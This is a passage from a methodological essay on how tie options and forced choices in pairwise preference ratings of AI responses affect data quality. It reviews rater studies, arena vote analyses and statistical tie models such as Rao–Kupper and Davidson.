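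Neither explanation is enough by itself. Scale AI also supplied the raters for HelpSteer2, where results clustered in the middle, and the HelpSteer3 coding prompts also came from ShareGPT. The contractor may have changed its training between the two projects, or coding may produce clearer winners. Still, raters given the same seven options produced quite different shares of near-ties.

### Explaining the choice

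HelpSteer2 raters also had to write a reason for each choice. In about 8 percent of the reasons, they didn't say which response was better. Some raters listed each response's strengths and weaknesses, and some wrote that the two were equal, although the form had no such option. Wang and colleagues left these reasons out of their collection of explanations because they wanted only those that identified a better response. The excluded reasons would be among the more useful answers for studying ties, since they show that some raters chose a response they didn't think was better.

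HelpSteer3 asked raters to explain their preference in one or two sentences, typically 10 to 50 words, with a fixed opening such as "Response 1 is slightly better than Response 2". That opening is eight words long, so adding "more concise" brings it to ten. The guidelines ban vague reasons, but a remark about length can be specific and true even if the rater has barely read the text. A rater who marks both responses invalid has to begin by stating that one is as unhelpful as the other.

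*PARIKSHA* asked for 20 to 35 seconds of spoken feedback with every answer, including "Both are equal". Raters who picked a winner had to explain why they had rejected the other response. Raters could still save reading time by ending the comparison early, but they had to give a reason for their answer. Experiments would be needed to show whether such requirements reduce low-effort ties.

### Where the six raters would end up

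Each format would sort the six raters of the Python scripts differently. The table shows which option each of the first five should choose if they follow the instructions. The sixth, who stopped reading, could choose almost any option.

| Format | Equal value | B a shade clearer | Speed against adaptability | Both unacceptable | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | tie | tie or B | tie | tie, with low scores | tie |
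| LMArena | tie | tie or B | tie | both bad | tie or no vote |
| NVIDIA | tie | tie or B | tie | both bad | skip |
| *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* | tie | tie or B | tie | both bad / cannot judge | both bad / cannot judge |
| Üstün and colleagues | both good | both good or B | both good | both bad | no suitable answer |
| *PARIKSHA* | A or B | B | A or B | both are equal | both are equal |
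| *PADMÉ* | a guess | leaning towards B | a guess | a guess | a guess |
| HelpSteer2 | shorter response | B | shorter response | neither valid | skip |

No format in the table distinguishes responses of equal value from responses whose different strengths balance out. HelpSteer2 comes closest with its ranked criteria, but these don't include speed or adaptability, so both raters end up choosing the shorter script. The NVIDIA arena distinguishes the other cases fairly well, as long as people who can't tell which response is better are willing to skip.

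HelpSteer3 tries to keep non-programmers from rating code. Its general raters had to flag any task that required them to understand non-trivial code and leave it unrated, while the coding prompts went to people with software engineering experience. This is probably better than a "cannot judge" button, which an expert may be too embarrassed to use, but it still relies on raters to recognise what they don't understand.

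### The easiest button for someone who hasn't read

When an interface offers a plain "tie" and requires no explanation, "tie" is probably the easiest choice for a rater to defend, since the rater doesn't have to judge whether either response is correct. "Both good" is riskier, because a single serious mistake in either response can prove the rater wrong. "Both bad" is riskier still if one response is clearly fine. An employer who wants to catch careless work may therefore learn more from a false "both good" than from a questionable tie.

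A rater who skips a pair claims even less about the responses, but raters who are paid only for completed pairs may not want to skip. A visitor to Arena can leave without voting.

Without a tie button, the easiest answer depends on the other rules. In *PADMÉ*, raters can submit a pair with an arrow key, a confidence key and Enter, and a guess takes as many keystrokes as a certain answer. Under HelpSteer's tie-break rule, a careful rater who finds the responses equal should choose the shorter one as "slightly better". A hurried rater can give the same answer after a glance at the page, so the lack of effort is hard to detect.

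This ranking of the buttons is inferred from their wording and rules, not from measured effort. Measuring effort would require recording how long raters spend before pressing each button on comparable pairs, since a quick "tie" can be reasonable for two short, identical answers but not for two long ones.

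## Do ties reflect the responses or the raters?

Many people say "don't know" in a survey because they have barely heard of the issue. Raters need less outside knowledge because both responses are on the screen. People in the Prince William Sound survey also needed less, because they heard a long briefing before they voted. Missing information should therefore explain a smaller share of ties than of "don't know" answers.

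It will still explain some ties, such as the one from the rater who had never programmed. But a tie can also be the correct answer, because two AI responses can be equally good or even identical. Most opinion questions don't allow for this, since "support" and "oppose" can't be the same answer. Still, raters comparing responses are probably more tempted to save effort than people answering surveys, since a survey question takes seconds and a pair of long responses takes minutes.

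If ties mostly report indifference, they should follow a different pattern from ties that mostly come from low effort.

| | Ties from indifference | Ties from low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness of quality | Common when the responses are about equal, rare when one is clearly better | Also common when one response is clearly better |
| Time taken | At least as slow as choosing a winner | Faster than choosing a winner |
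| Position in the session | Steady, if the pairs come in random order | More frequent as raters tire |
| Differences between raters | Raters tie on the same pairs | Raters tie on different pairs, and some tie far more often |

More ties between close responses could reflect real indifference, but satisficing theory also predicts them, because close responses are harder to compare. Pairs with a clear winner are therefore more informative. Honest raters can also have very different tie rates if their discrimination thresholds differ. In that case, a rater with a high threshold should tie on nearly all the pairs that a rater with a low threshold ties on, and on others too, whereas low-effort ties could fall on any pair.

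### Search results with and without a tie option

Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, compared preference judgments with and without a tie option, using web pages instead of AI responses. Crowdworkers saw a search query and two pages, and said which page was more relevant. One version of the task forced them to choose, while the other also let them answer that the two pages were equivalent.

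The pages came from TREC, a long-running programme for testing search engines, and its trained judges had already graded them. For each of 12 queries, Hui and Berberich picked four irrelevant pages, four relevant ones and four highly relevant ones, which made 66 pairs per query. At least three workers judged each pair. Workers earned $0.15 for eight pairs and a test question, and lost access to the task if they got too many test questions wrong.

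| | Forced choice | Tie option |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were ties | – | 39% |
| Agreement between workers (Fleiss kappa) | 0.498 | 0.253 |
| Transitivity | 96% | 75% |
| Average time to answer after reading | 1.79 seconds | 2.07 seconds |
| Average total time per pair | 34.2 seconds | 32.4 seconds |

Hui and Berberich concluded that the tie option made the judgments significantly worse. Their explanation was that workers seemed to disagree about how large a difference had to be to count. To check, they merged the two answers that picked a winner and looked only at whether workers had called a pair a tie. Kappa fell to 0.073, which means two workers agreed on whether a pair was a tie about 56 percent of the time, when chance alone would produce 52 percent. So for any one query, knowing which two pages a worker saw barely helped predict whether that worker would press "equivalent".

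This is the most direct evidence that ties depend on the rater, but it doesn't show that thresholds were the cause. Workers who sometimes pressed "equivalent" to save effort would have produced the same low agreement. The test questions probably kept out workers who always pressed it, since only 27 percent of the pairs had equal grades, but those who occasionally pressed it to save effort could have passed.

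Ties also depended on the pages, at least once Hui and Berberich had combined each pair's answers by majority vote. The combined answer was a tie for 60 percent of the pairs with equal TREC grades and 31 percent of the pairs with different grades. Pairs with different grades still made up 181 of the 310 tied pairs because there were many more of them. Some of those ties may have been reasonable, since two pages with different grades can be close in quality, and Hui and Berberich found about 20 pages on which the workers seemed to have caught the TREC judges' mistakes.

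For the 576 pairs with different grades, the two formats compare as follows.

| Combined answer | Forced choice | Tie option |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the TREC grades | 81% | 62% |
| Contradicts the TREC grades | 19% | 7% |
| Tie | – | 31% |

With a tie option, workers gave about a quarter fewer right answers and nearly two thirds fewer wrong ones. If the untied pairs would have had the same winners without the option, the forced answers on the tied pairs must have been right about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 81 percent for all forced answers. The estimate is rough, because different groups of workers did the two versions, but it suggests that the ties hid some weak preferences and few clear ones.

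Hui and Berberich's own measure of quality penalizes ties more heavily. It counts a tie on a pair with different grades as a full error, the same as picking the wrong page. When a pair has equal grades, no forced choice can match the TREC judges, so Hui and Berberich had to decide how to score these choices. They assumed that half were right, which gave the forced-choice version 74 percent and the version with ties 61 percent. If none count as right, the forced-choice version falls to 59 percent, slightly below the version with ties.

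### What the lower agreement means

Adding an "equivalent" option can lower kappa even if workers are just as careful, so the fall from 0.498 to 0.253 does not mean that care halved. Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for a change in the question. Suppose two workers both think page A is slightly better. If they have to choose, both pick A and they agree. If they can also answer "equivalent", the one with the higher threshold for stating a preference may choose that, even though their opinion of the pages is the same. In kappa, this counts as just as much of a disagreement as if one had picked A and the other B.

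The groups of workers also differed. The forced-choice workers judged 55 pairs each on average and the others only 20, so about 50 people did the forced-choice version and nearly 150 did the other. A larger group with less practice would probably agree less under any format.

Transitivity has a similar problem. If page X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X should beat Z. This held for 96 percent of all sets of three pages when workers had to choose, and 75 percent when they could tie. But random answers would pass this test 75 percent of the time with two options, and only about 45 percent of the time with three options picked in the proportions the workers used. The judgments with ties therefore did better against chance than the raw figures imply, though still worse than the forced choices.

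Nearly all the failures involved ties. Sets with no ties passed 98 percent of the time, sets with one tie 90 percent, and sets with two or more only 32 percent. A set with two or more ties passes only if all three pairs are ties, and an honest rater can easily break that rule. Suppose three pages are worth 70, 74 and 78 points to someone who ignores differences of less than five points. The first page ties with the second and the second with the third, but the third beats the first. If the ties had fallen at random, about 18 percent of these sets would have passed instead of 32 percent, so the ties clustered on similar pages to some extent.

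The timing results are mild evidence against widespread shortcuts. If every tie had taken half as long as a forced choice, the tie option would have cut the average total time by nearly seven seconds. The actual difference was less than two seconds and could be due to chance (p = 0.17). But the same small difference would appear if a quarter of the ties took half the usual time and the rest took as long as any other answer. Separate times for ties and choices would have helped to distinguish these cases, but Hui and Berberich didn't report them.

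Workers with the tie option also took about a quarter of a second longer to answer after reading. Hui and Berberich suggest that these workers first had to decide whether the difference between the pages was large enough to report, and then which page was better. The extra time could also be due to chance (p = 0.10).

### Raters who tie often and raters who never do

If thresholds vary as much as Hui and Berberich think, some people should choose ties much more often than others, even among experts. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to compare paintings on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They worked in three panels of five, one for each type of painting. Everyone on a panel judged the same 612 pairs on all five criteria, making 3,060 judgments each. The specialists'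 tie rates ranged from 0 to 25.7 percent.

At the extremes, one expert answered as if ties weren't allowed, while another reported nearly 800 ties. The panels saw different paintings, which may explain some of the gap, and Zhao and colleagues don't report the range within each panel.

Experts who tied more often agreed less with their panel's consensus. Zhao and colleagues suggest that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. That may be right, but the ranking method could also explain part of the pattern. They derived each expert's ranking of the paintings from that expert's comparisons, and a ranking based on fewer clear wins will usually be noisier. They also don't report the size of the correlation, and with only 15 experts, one or two people could account for much of it.

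Carelessness seems less likely to explain the ties here than in crowdwork. The experts had to look at each pair for at least ten seconds, and their median times were between 21 and 28 seconds for all five judgments. When a pair came up again, they gave the same answer 78 to 93 percent of the time. Yet 3,060 judgments is a lot of work, and Zhao and colleagues don't say whether the experts with the most ties were also the fastest or the least consistent.

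An expert who never chooses a tie may have noticed a difference every time, or may have felt that a specialist ought to have an opinion. Most people who tasted identical potato chips named a favourite, so the absence of ties doesn't necessarily mean the expert is more perceptive.

In the data used by *BayesJudge* (2026), raters scored text summaries separately, and the researchers later turned the scores into comparisons, so nobody had a tie option. Across 1,000 pairs of summaries, the two scores matched 15.9 percent of the time for three experts and 13.9 percent for five crowdworkers. *BayesJudge* takes the similar rates as a sign that both groups understood the tie option similarly, but matching scores are little evidence of which raters would choose a tie if they could.

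Raters can agree well about ties when the task has right answers. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people judged the same 100 pairs of reasoning paths. For each pair, they could prefer either path or call the two "equally good" or "equally bad". They reported 53, 41 and 48 ties. All three gave the same answer on 70 pairs, and kappa was 0.71, even though four options leave more room for disagreement than the three Hui and Berberich used. A high tie rate can therefore mostly reflect the responses.

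### Two analyses of arena votes

If ties on public arenas reflect the quality of the responses, they should be most common between evenly matched models. Two analyses of arena votes reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether they are.

Tang and colleagues looked at individual votes. They had the language model GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely as usual on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. If 35 percent of votes are normally draws, about 48 percent would be draws on the easiest prompts. On the most subjective prompts, voters were more likely than usual to pick a winner.

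Tang and colleagues sorted all 106,000 votes in their largest dataset by the gap between the two models' ratings. Draws were about as common between models with quite different ratings as between models with similar ones, except in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps, where draws were 4 to 11 percent rarer.

They also tested whether draws help rate models. Four rating systems processed the votes in order, predicting each result before updating on it. When the systems ignored draws in their updates, their predictions improved by 0.5 to 3 percent on average, even though the results they predicted still included draws. Leaving out the same number of votes at random didn't help. If a draw were good evidence that two models were equally strong, ignoring draws should have made the predictions worse. The gains were small. The largest was for Elo ratings on a dataset of questions about images,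 where the share of correct predictions rose from 42.8 to 45.1 percent.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* looked at pairs of models instead, and included only pairs with at least 200 non-tie votes. The correlation between a pair's tie rate and its winning margin was −0.575, so closely matched models tied more often. The median tie rate was 11.4 percent overall and 21.1 percent for pairs in which the stronger model won no more than 60 percent of the non-tie votes. The margins excluded ties, so ties can't have created this correlation simply by shrinking the margins.

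The correlation in the paper's main analysis is based on just the 34 pairs that had enough votes, and only six of those were nearly even. With so few pairs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.8.

The most obvious difference between the two analyses is the unit, which is a single vote in one and a pair of models in the other. A single vote depends heavily on the prompt, while averaging hundreds of votes for the same two models removes most of the variation between prompts and leaves the difference between the models. This can't fully explain the different results, because Tang and colleagues also averaged thousands of votes within each range of rating gaps and would have seen it if close models had tied twice as often in their data.

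The spread of model strengths may matter more. In the median pair with enough votes, the stronger model won 82 percent of the decided votes, which corresponds to a gap of about 265 Elo points. A sample with both one-sided pairs like this and nearly even ones can reveal a pattern that is hard to see among models of similar strength. Tang and colleagues also used overall ratings, which depend on results against every opponent, so one of two models with the same rating can still win far more of their direct comparisons.

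The two analyses may not count the same votes as ties. Tang and colleagues' single draw category covers 30 to 40 percent of votes. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* doesn't specify whether its arena ties include "both bad" votes. They may not, since its tie rate is much lower. Two models can both fail a hard prompt even if one is usually much better, so counting "both bad" as a draw would weaken any link between draws and how closely matched the models are.

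Neither analysis measured how close the responses were. A strong model and a weak one will probably give the same answer when someone asks for the capital of France, and a voter who calls that a tie is accurately reporting that the responses are equal. Tang and colleagues therefore have good evidence against treating a draw as a sign that two models are equally strong, but their results are compatible with voters reporting ties honestly.

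Their results also fit poorly with the prediction that people satisfice more when a task is difficult, since draws were no more common on the hardest prompts than on moderately hard ones. But GPT-4.1 graded the difficulty of the prompts rather than the difficulty of comparing the responses. Visitors may also care less about the easiest prompts. Someone who types "hello" to see what happens has little reason to study two greetings, and may press "tie" out of boredom when the greetings really are equally good.

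### Shared ties and split votes

When several people judge the same pair, their individual answers can show whether they were indifferent or disagreed. Counting a tie as half a vote for each response hides this difference, because four ties and a two-two split both give each response 50 percent.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should distinguish these cases. They reject the idea that ties are noise and describe several ties on the same pair as shared indifference. They say people can't always rank two options, because some are roughly equal and others have strengths that can't be compared, as with the fast script and the adaptable one. They acknowledge that legitimate differences between raters are still hard to separate from sloppy work, even when raters explain their answers.

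In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how common split votes are in two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of responses and could call it a tie. For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues worked out preferences from each rater's separate helpfulness scores for the two responses, so a tie means equal scores. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Diverging pairs made up 39 percent of MultiPref and 24 percent of HelpSteer2.

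Much of the disagreement seemed to be about taste. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the diverging pairs and found that response length played a part in 38 percent of the cases from MultiPref and 44 percent from HelpSteer2, while errors played a part in 14 and 24 percent. Unclear prompts also divided raters. When a user told a model to pretend to be a database server, one response described itself as a server, while the other acted as one by showing a command prompt.

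An AI judge is a partial check on whether shared ties come from the responses, because it doesn't get tired or earn more by working faster. Zhang and colleagues gave one the same pairs and recorded how often it picked a winner.

| How the human raters answered | AI judge named a winner, MultiPref | AI judge named a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly tied | 42.6% | 51.9% |
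| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |

In MultiPref, the AI judge named a winner much less often when most raters had chosen a tie. These pairs must differ in a way the judge could detect, so the ties weren't just due to careless raters. The difference is smaller in HelpSteer2, where no rater had explicitly chosen a tie. Zhang and colleagues were more concerned about the diverging pairs, on which the judge picked a winner about as often as when raters agreed. Reward models had the same problem.

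If raters gave low-effort ties at random, they would rarely tie on the same pair. If four raters each did this on 20 percent of pairs, at least three of them would tie on less than 3 percent of pairs. But low-effort ties may not be random, because all four raters might give one when a pair is very long or dull. A shared tie is therefore better evidence of indifference when both responses are short than when both are long.

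A pair is harder to interpret when two people choose A and two press "tie". The two who press "tie" may need a larger difference before they choose a response, or they may have less expertise or less patience. Most preference datasets don't even show such splits, because they have only one rater per pair or publish only a combined answer.

### Speed and fatigue

How long a rater takes to choose a tie could help show whether they made an effort. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) notes that people often answer faster when they have a stronger preference. A tie that reflects real indifference should therefore be among a rater's slower answers, while a low-effort tie should be among the fastest.

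Response times can be compared only within one rater and one kind of task, because some people read faster than others and some pairs are longer. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore compare times only within similar groups, such as answers from the same person. The response times in their own tests were simulated.

Average times could also hide low-effort ties. If a rater usually takes seven minutes to pick a winner, and half of their ties take twelve minutes and the other half take two, the ties also average seven minutes. The low-effort ties would show up only as a separate cluster of fast answers.

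Zhu and Carterette (2010), in *An Analysis of Assessor Behavior in Crowdsourced Preference Judgments*, came close to testing for fatigue, but they reported only how long answers took at each point in the session, not how often they were "no preference". Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk were paid $0.13 to compare 17 pairs of search-page layouts in random order, with a "no preference" option. Of the 25 workers in the main analysis, 17 started slowly, soon sped up and then kept a steady pace. Zhu and Carterette attributed this to learning, so a rater who speeds up isn't necessarily getting careless. Another six kept switching between fast and slow answers, perhaps because their attention wandered.

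They had also screened the workers with two pairs of identical responses, the sixth and the fifteenth, and rejected eight people who stated a preference on them. This screening doesn't filter out low-effort ties, because someone who pressed "no preference" all 17 times would have passed.

The predictions about time and position in the session remain untested, because none of these studies compares how long the same raters took over ties and over choices, or reports whether ties became more common as a session went on. The prediction that honest raters' ties should overlap is also untested, though MultiPref's individual answers could be used to check it. The lack of evidence on fatigue is the most important gap, because the rise in no-opinion answers late in long interviews is among the better evidence for satisficing in surveys. Without a similar result for raters, the claim that they press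 "tie" to save effort rests mainly on their incentives.

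## Do forced choices add information or noise?

Hui and Berberich's results suggest that when workers had to choose between two pages that would otherwise have tied, they were right about 62 percent of the time. Over thousands of pairs, these answers add information, but about 38 percent of them are wrong, and the dataset records them all in the same way as confident choices.

### Guesses that beat chance

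The classic evidence for forcing a choice dates from 1884. In *On Small Differences in Sensation*, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and the psychologist Joseph Jastrow tested whether some differences are too small for a person to perceive at all. They served as their own subjects. A modified postal scale pressed on the subject's fingertip, and the pressure either rose slightly and fell back or fell slightly and rose again, in an order set by a shuffled pack of cards. The subject had to name the change even if he felt nothing, then rate his confidence from 0 to 3. Zero meant that he had no preference, "so that it seemed nonsensical to answer at all".

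With a tie option, the subject's zero-confidence answers would presumably have been ties. If he really couldn't perceive the changes, those answers should have been wrong as often as right.

| Subject and weights used | Answers with zero confidence | Share of these that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Peirce, 15 to 60 grams | 706 of 1,125 | 62% |
| Jastrow, 15 to 60 grams | 1,123 of 1,975 | 70% |
| Jastrow, 5 to 20 grams | 1,560 of 1,675 | 67% |

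Jastrow's figures may be somewhat too high. Each set of 25 trials had 12 of one change and 13 of the other, and Peirce and Jastrow admit that Jastrow unconsciously got into the habit of counting them. Someone who knew all the earlier cards in a set and always named the change with more cards left would be right about 60 percent of the time without feeling any change. They don't report this habit for Peirce, though, and 62 percent correct in 706 guesses is far more than luck would produce.

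Jastrow's confidence also depended on the other weights he had felt that day. When the heaviest weight went from 60 grams to 20, his judgment improved, but the share of answers with zero confidence rose from 57 to 93 percent. Peirce and Jastrow thought this was because the large difference was no longer fresh in his memory. How readily raters press "tie" may likewise depend on the other pairs in the batch.

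These experiments support forcing a choice when a difference exists. One pressure was always greater than the other, but two AI responses may be equally good. Both men were also trying hard, so the experiments don't show what a bored rater does without a tie option.

A recent experiment with an AI judge also found preferences behind apparent ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score responses one at a time from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 60 percent of a sample of 7,000 pairs had equal scores. When Landesberg showed it both responses together and asked which was better, with "tie" as an allowed answer, it chose "tie" only 3.9 percent of the time.

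GPT-5 gave both responses the same score in 3,662 pairs where the dataset's reference scores favoured one. When it compared those responses directly, it named a winner 98 percent of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5 percent. Accuracy was 66.3 percent when the reference scores were close and 94.1 percent when they were far apart.

Equal scores resemble low-effort ties in that GPT-5 had not yet compared the two responses. The experiment shows how much information about preferences a direct comparison can recover. It is weaker evidence for removing the tie option, since GPT-5 could still choose a tie and had no incentive to save effort.

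### Slight preferences three days later

If forced answers reflect real preferences, people should give similar answers when they see the same pair again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this. Participants compared two responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. They answered on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

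People who had called one response "much better" preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9 percent), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6 percent) for "slightly better." The researchers considered the slight preferences too inconsistent and tested their models only on the strong ones.

If people can't repeat the slight preferences they chose to report, the preferences a survey forces them to state should be even less stable. That inference is reasonable, but the sample is small. The true repeat rate for slight preferences could be anywhere from about 41 to 74 percent, and the difference between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance (p = 0.17). The test also provides no direct evidence about ties, because none of the 75 pairs was first rated "about the same".

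A repeat rate of 58.6 percent is also less damning than it looks. Suppose a person leans towards one response and picks it with probability p each time. Two answers match if both follow the lean or both go against it:

$$\text{repeat rate} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

A repeat rate of 58.6 percent would mean that each answer follows the person's lean about 71 percent of the time. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers counted a switch to "about the same" as a change of side. Slight preferences seem noisy, but they can still add information in a large dataset.

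### What more votes can't reveal

Collecting more answers reduces random noise, but forcing a choice can lose information that more answers won't recover. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied cases in which a rater considers more than one answer correct, which they call rating indeterminacy. For example, a comment may be toxic on one reading and harmless on another.

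Suppose 50 percent of raters consider a comment toxic, 20 percent consider it harmless, and 30 percent would accept either answer. If everyone must choose and the last group splits evenly, 65 percent will answer "toxic". The result would be the same if everyone had a firm view and 65 percent thought the comment toxic. Asking another thousand people would measure the 65 percent more precisely, but it wouldn't distinguish between these two cases.

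Guerdan and colleagues proved that the original shares can be worked out from the answers only if the question has a separate answer for every combination that a rater might accept. For a yes-or-no question, this means adding a "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. In a comparison, a tie option with clear instructions provides that separate answer for raters who would accept either response as the winner.

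The information that forced choices leave out can change practical decisions, such as which AI judge to use. Guerdan and colleagues looked at which judge best matched human raters on toxicity. One judge ranked first when they took into account every answer a rater found reasonable, but seventh out of eight when they used forced choices. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers nine models and 11 tasks, including relevance and factuality. In the worst case, choosing a judge by how well it matched forced answers led to one that performed 31 percent worse. Because this is the worst case across several kinds of rating task, it doesn't show how much harm forced choices typically do when people compare two responses.

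Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved a similar result for comparisons. A 50–50 split can come from raters who all waver, from two equal groups with firm and opposite preferences, or from indifferent raters choosing at random. In a 70–30 split for A, as many as 60 percent of the raters could be indifferent, if they split evenly and the other 40 percent all prefer A.

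Showing people the same pair twice helps identify those with firm preferences on either side, because they give the same answer again. It can't separate people whose preferences waver from people who choose at random, since both groups change their answers. Adding a tie option can separate them, so Saravanan and colleagues recommend using both repeated pairs and a tie option. They tested their method only on artificial data.

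The proof assumes that the tie option reveals indifference that was already there. Satisficing theory predicts that the option also creates low-effort ties. The method would count those ties as indifference too, so it can't show whether a tie reflects real indifference or low effort.

### Formulas with room for ties

Using ties as data requires a formula that predicts them. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't allow ties. It sets the gap between the two responses' scores, d = r(A) − r(B), equal to the logarithm of the odds that A wins. Peirce and Jastrow had found that average confidence rose roughly in proportion to the same quantity.

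Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe the two best-known extensions. Rao and Kupper's, from 1967, works much like Bi and colleagues' model of taste tests, in which people report only impressions stronger than their discrimination threshold. If ν is e raised to the power of the threshold, then

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+\nu e^{-d}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu^2-1}{(1+\nu e^{-d})(1+\nu e^{d})}$$

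Roger Davidson's version, from 1970, starts from a rule about choices. The odds of A against B should stay the same whether or not people can tie. With κ setting how common ties are,

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\kappa}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\kappa}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\kappa}$$

Chen and colleagues set ν to 3 and κ to 1, so that equally good responses tie half the time. The chance of a tie falls as the gap in quality grows.

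| Score gap d | A's chance without ties | Chance of a tie, Rao–Kupper | Chance of a tie, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 42% | 47% |
| 2 | 88% | 25% | 39% |
| 4 | 98% | 5% | 21% |

Neither formula describes low-effort ties, because a rater who hasn't compared the responses doesn't know how close they are. If raters skip a share s of all pairs and press "tie" on them, the chance of a tie becomes

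$$P(\text{tie}) = s + (1-s)\,P_0(\text{tie})$$

where P₀ comes from either model. Suppose the gap is 4 and raters skip a fifth of the pairs. The Rao–Kupper tie rate rises from 5 to 24 percent, which is about what the formula predicts for a gap of 2. An analyst who assumed that every tie was honest would take these ties as evidence that the responses were much closer than they are.

The cause of ties also determines whether to drop them or count them as half-votes. The next table shows the gap an analyst would measure with the Bradley–Terry formula if the true gap were 1.

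| Why raters tie | Measured gap if ties are dropped | Measured gap with half-votes |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, as in Rao–Kupper | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| Davidson's rule | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Low effort on a random 40% of pairs | 1.00 | 0.57 |

Counting each tie as half a vote for each response makes the gap between A and B too small in every row. Dropping ties works well under Davidson's rule and for random low-effort ties, but it exaggerates the gap if raters choose a tie whenever their preference falls below a threshold. The threshold removes a larger share of the votes for B, which tend to be weaker, than of the votes for A.

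Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what happens when raters who follow the Rao–Kupper model have to choose. They assumed that people toss a coin on pairs they would have called ties, which shrinks the measured gap just as half-votes do. The shrinkage is never more than

$$\ln\!\left(\frac{1+\nu^2}{2\nu}\right)$$

which is 0.51 when ν is 3. Liu and colleagues propose correcting for it during training. The correction requires a value for ν, which forced choices alone can't supply.

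Whether forced choice adds information depends on whether raters who would have tied toss a coin. In Rao and Kupper's account, a rater who ties still has a faint impression of which response is better. If the rater follows that impression when forced to choose, the answers fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and a true gap of 1 is estimated as 1. On pairs that would have tied, the forced answers would be right 62 percent of the time, the same rate as Peirce's zero-confidence guesses. Forced choice therefore gives a better estimate than half-votes if raters use their faint impressions. If they toss coins, it gives the same estimate as half-votes but with more noise.

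### A thousand pairs

Suppose raters compare two models on 1,000 pairs of responses, with one rater per pair. In 200 pairs, the responses are equally good. In the other 800, raters who make the effort to compare the responses prefer model A 70 percent of the time. But raters don't make that effort on a quarter of the 800, regardless of how hard the pairs are to judge.

If raters have a tie option, they press "tie" on the 200 equal pairs and on the 200 they skip. A gets 420 of the 600 remaining votes and B gets 180, so A has 70 percent of the decisive votes. If each tie instead counts as half a vote for each response, A gets 420 plus 200, or 62 percent of the total.

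If raters have to choose, the result depends on what they do with the pairs they would have skipped by marking a tie. If they guess, A gets 62 percent, the same as with half-votes. If they read them, A gets 560 votes from the 800 unequal pairs and 100 from the equal ones, or 66 percent. Forcing a choice improves on half-votes in this example only if it gets raters to read.

Half-votes are also more precise than forced guesses, with a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points instead of 3.0.

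Raters probably skip hard pairs more often than clear ones, since satisficing theory predicts that they put less effort into difficult judgments. Suppose the 800 pairs consist of 400 clear ones, on which A wins 85 percent of the time, and 400 hard ones, on which A wins 55 percent. A still wins 70 percent overall. If the 200 skipped pairs are all hard, 400 of the 600 decisive votes come from clear pairs, and A's share of the decisive votes rises to 75 percent.

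| Pairs that raters skip | A's share, ties dropped | A's share, half-votes or forced guesses | A's share, forced and everyone does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 66% | 66% |
| 200 at random | 70% | 62% | 66% |
| 200 hard ones | 75% | 65% | 66% |
| 200 clear ones | 65% | 59% | 66% |

When raters skip hard pairs, making them read carefully and choose changes A's share by only one point compared with counting each tie as half a vote for each response, because careful reading of a hard pair yields little more than a guess. Dropping ties is the worse mistake in this case because it makes A's lead look too large. Forced choices make the biggest difference when raters skip pairs with a clear winner, which could happen if those responses are very long.

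The table assumes that guesses are fair coin tosses. If raters instead choose the longer response, and A's is longer in 80 percent of 200 randomly skipped pairs, A's share rises from 62 to 68 percent, more than the 66 percent it would get from careful raters.

### Simulated observers

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, compared forced choices with half-votes in a simulation of image-quality tests. Simulated observers judged five versions of an image, each one unit better than the last. One unit is the difference at which 75 percent of people choose the better image. When observers could answer "no preference", they did so if the difference fell below a threshold that varied randomly around an average of 0.7 units.

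Across 10,000 simulated experiments, the tie option narrowed the confidence intervals but made the estimated differences consistently too small. With these settings, counting ties as half-votes would shrink a true difference of 1 unit to about 0.88 if observers apply the threshold to their noisy impressions. The bias was large enough to cancel the benefit of the narrower intervals. Narrow intervals may also be more misleading than wide, unbiased ones because they make a biased estimate look precise.

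Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk therefore recommend forced choice unless the analysis includes a model of ties. Such a model needs people's answers to identical pairs as extra data.

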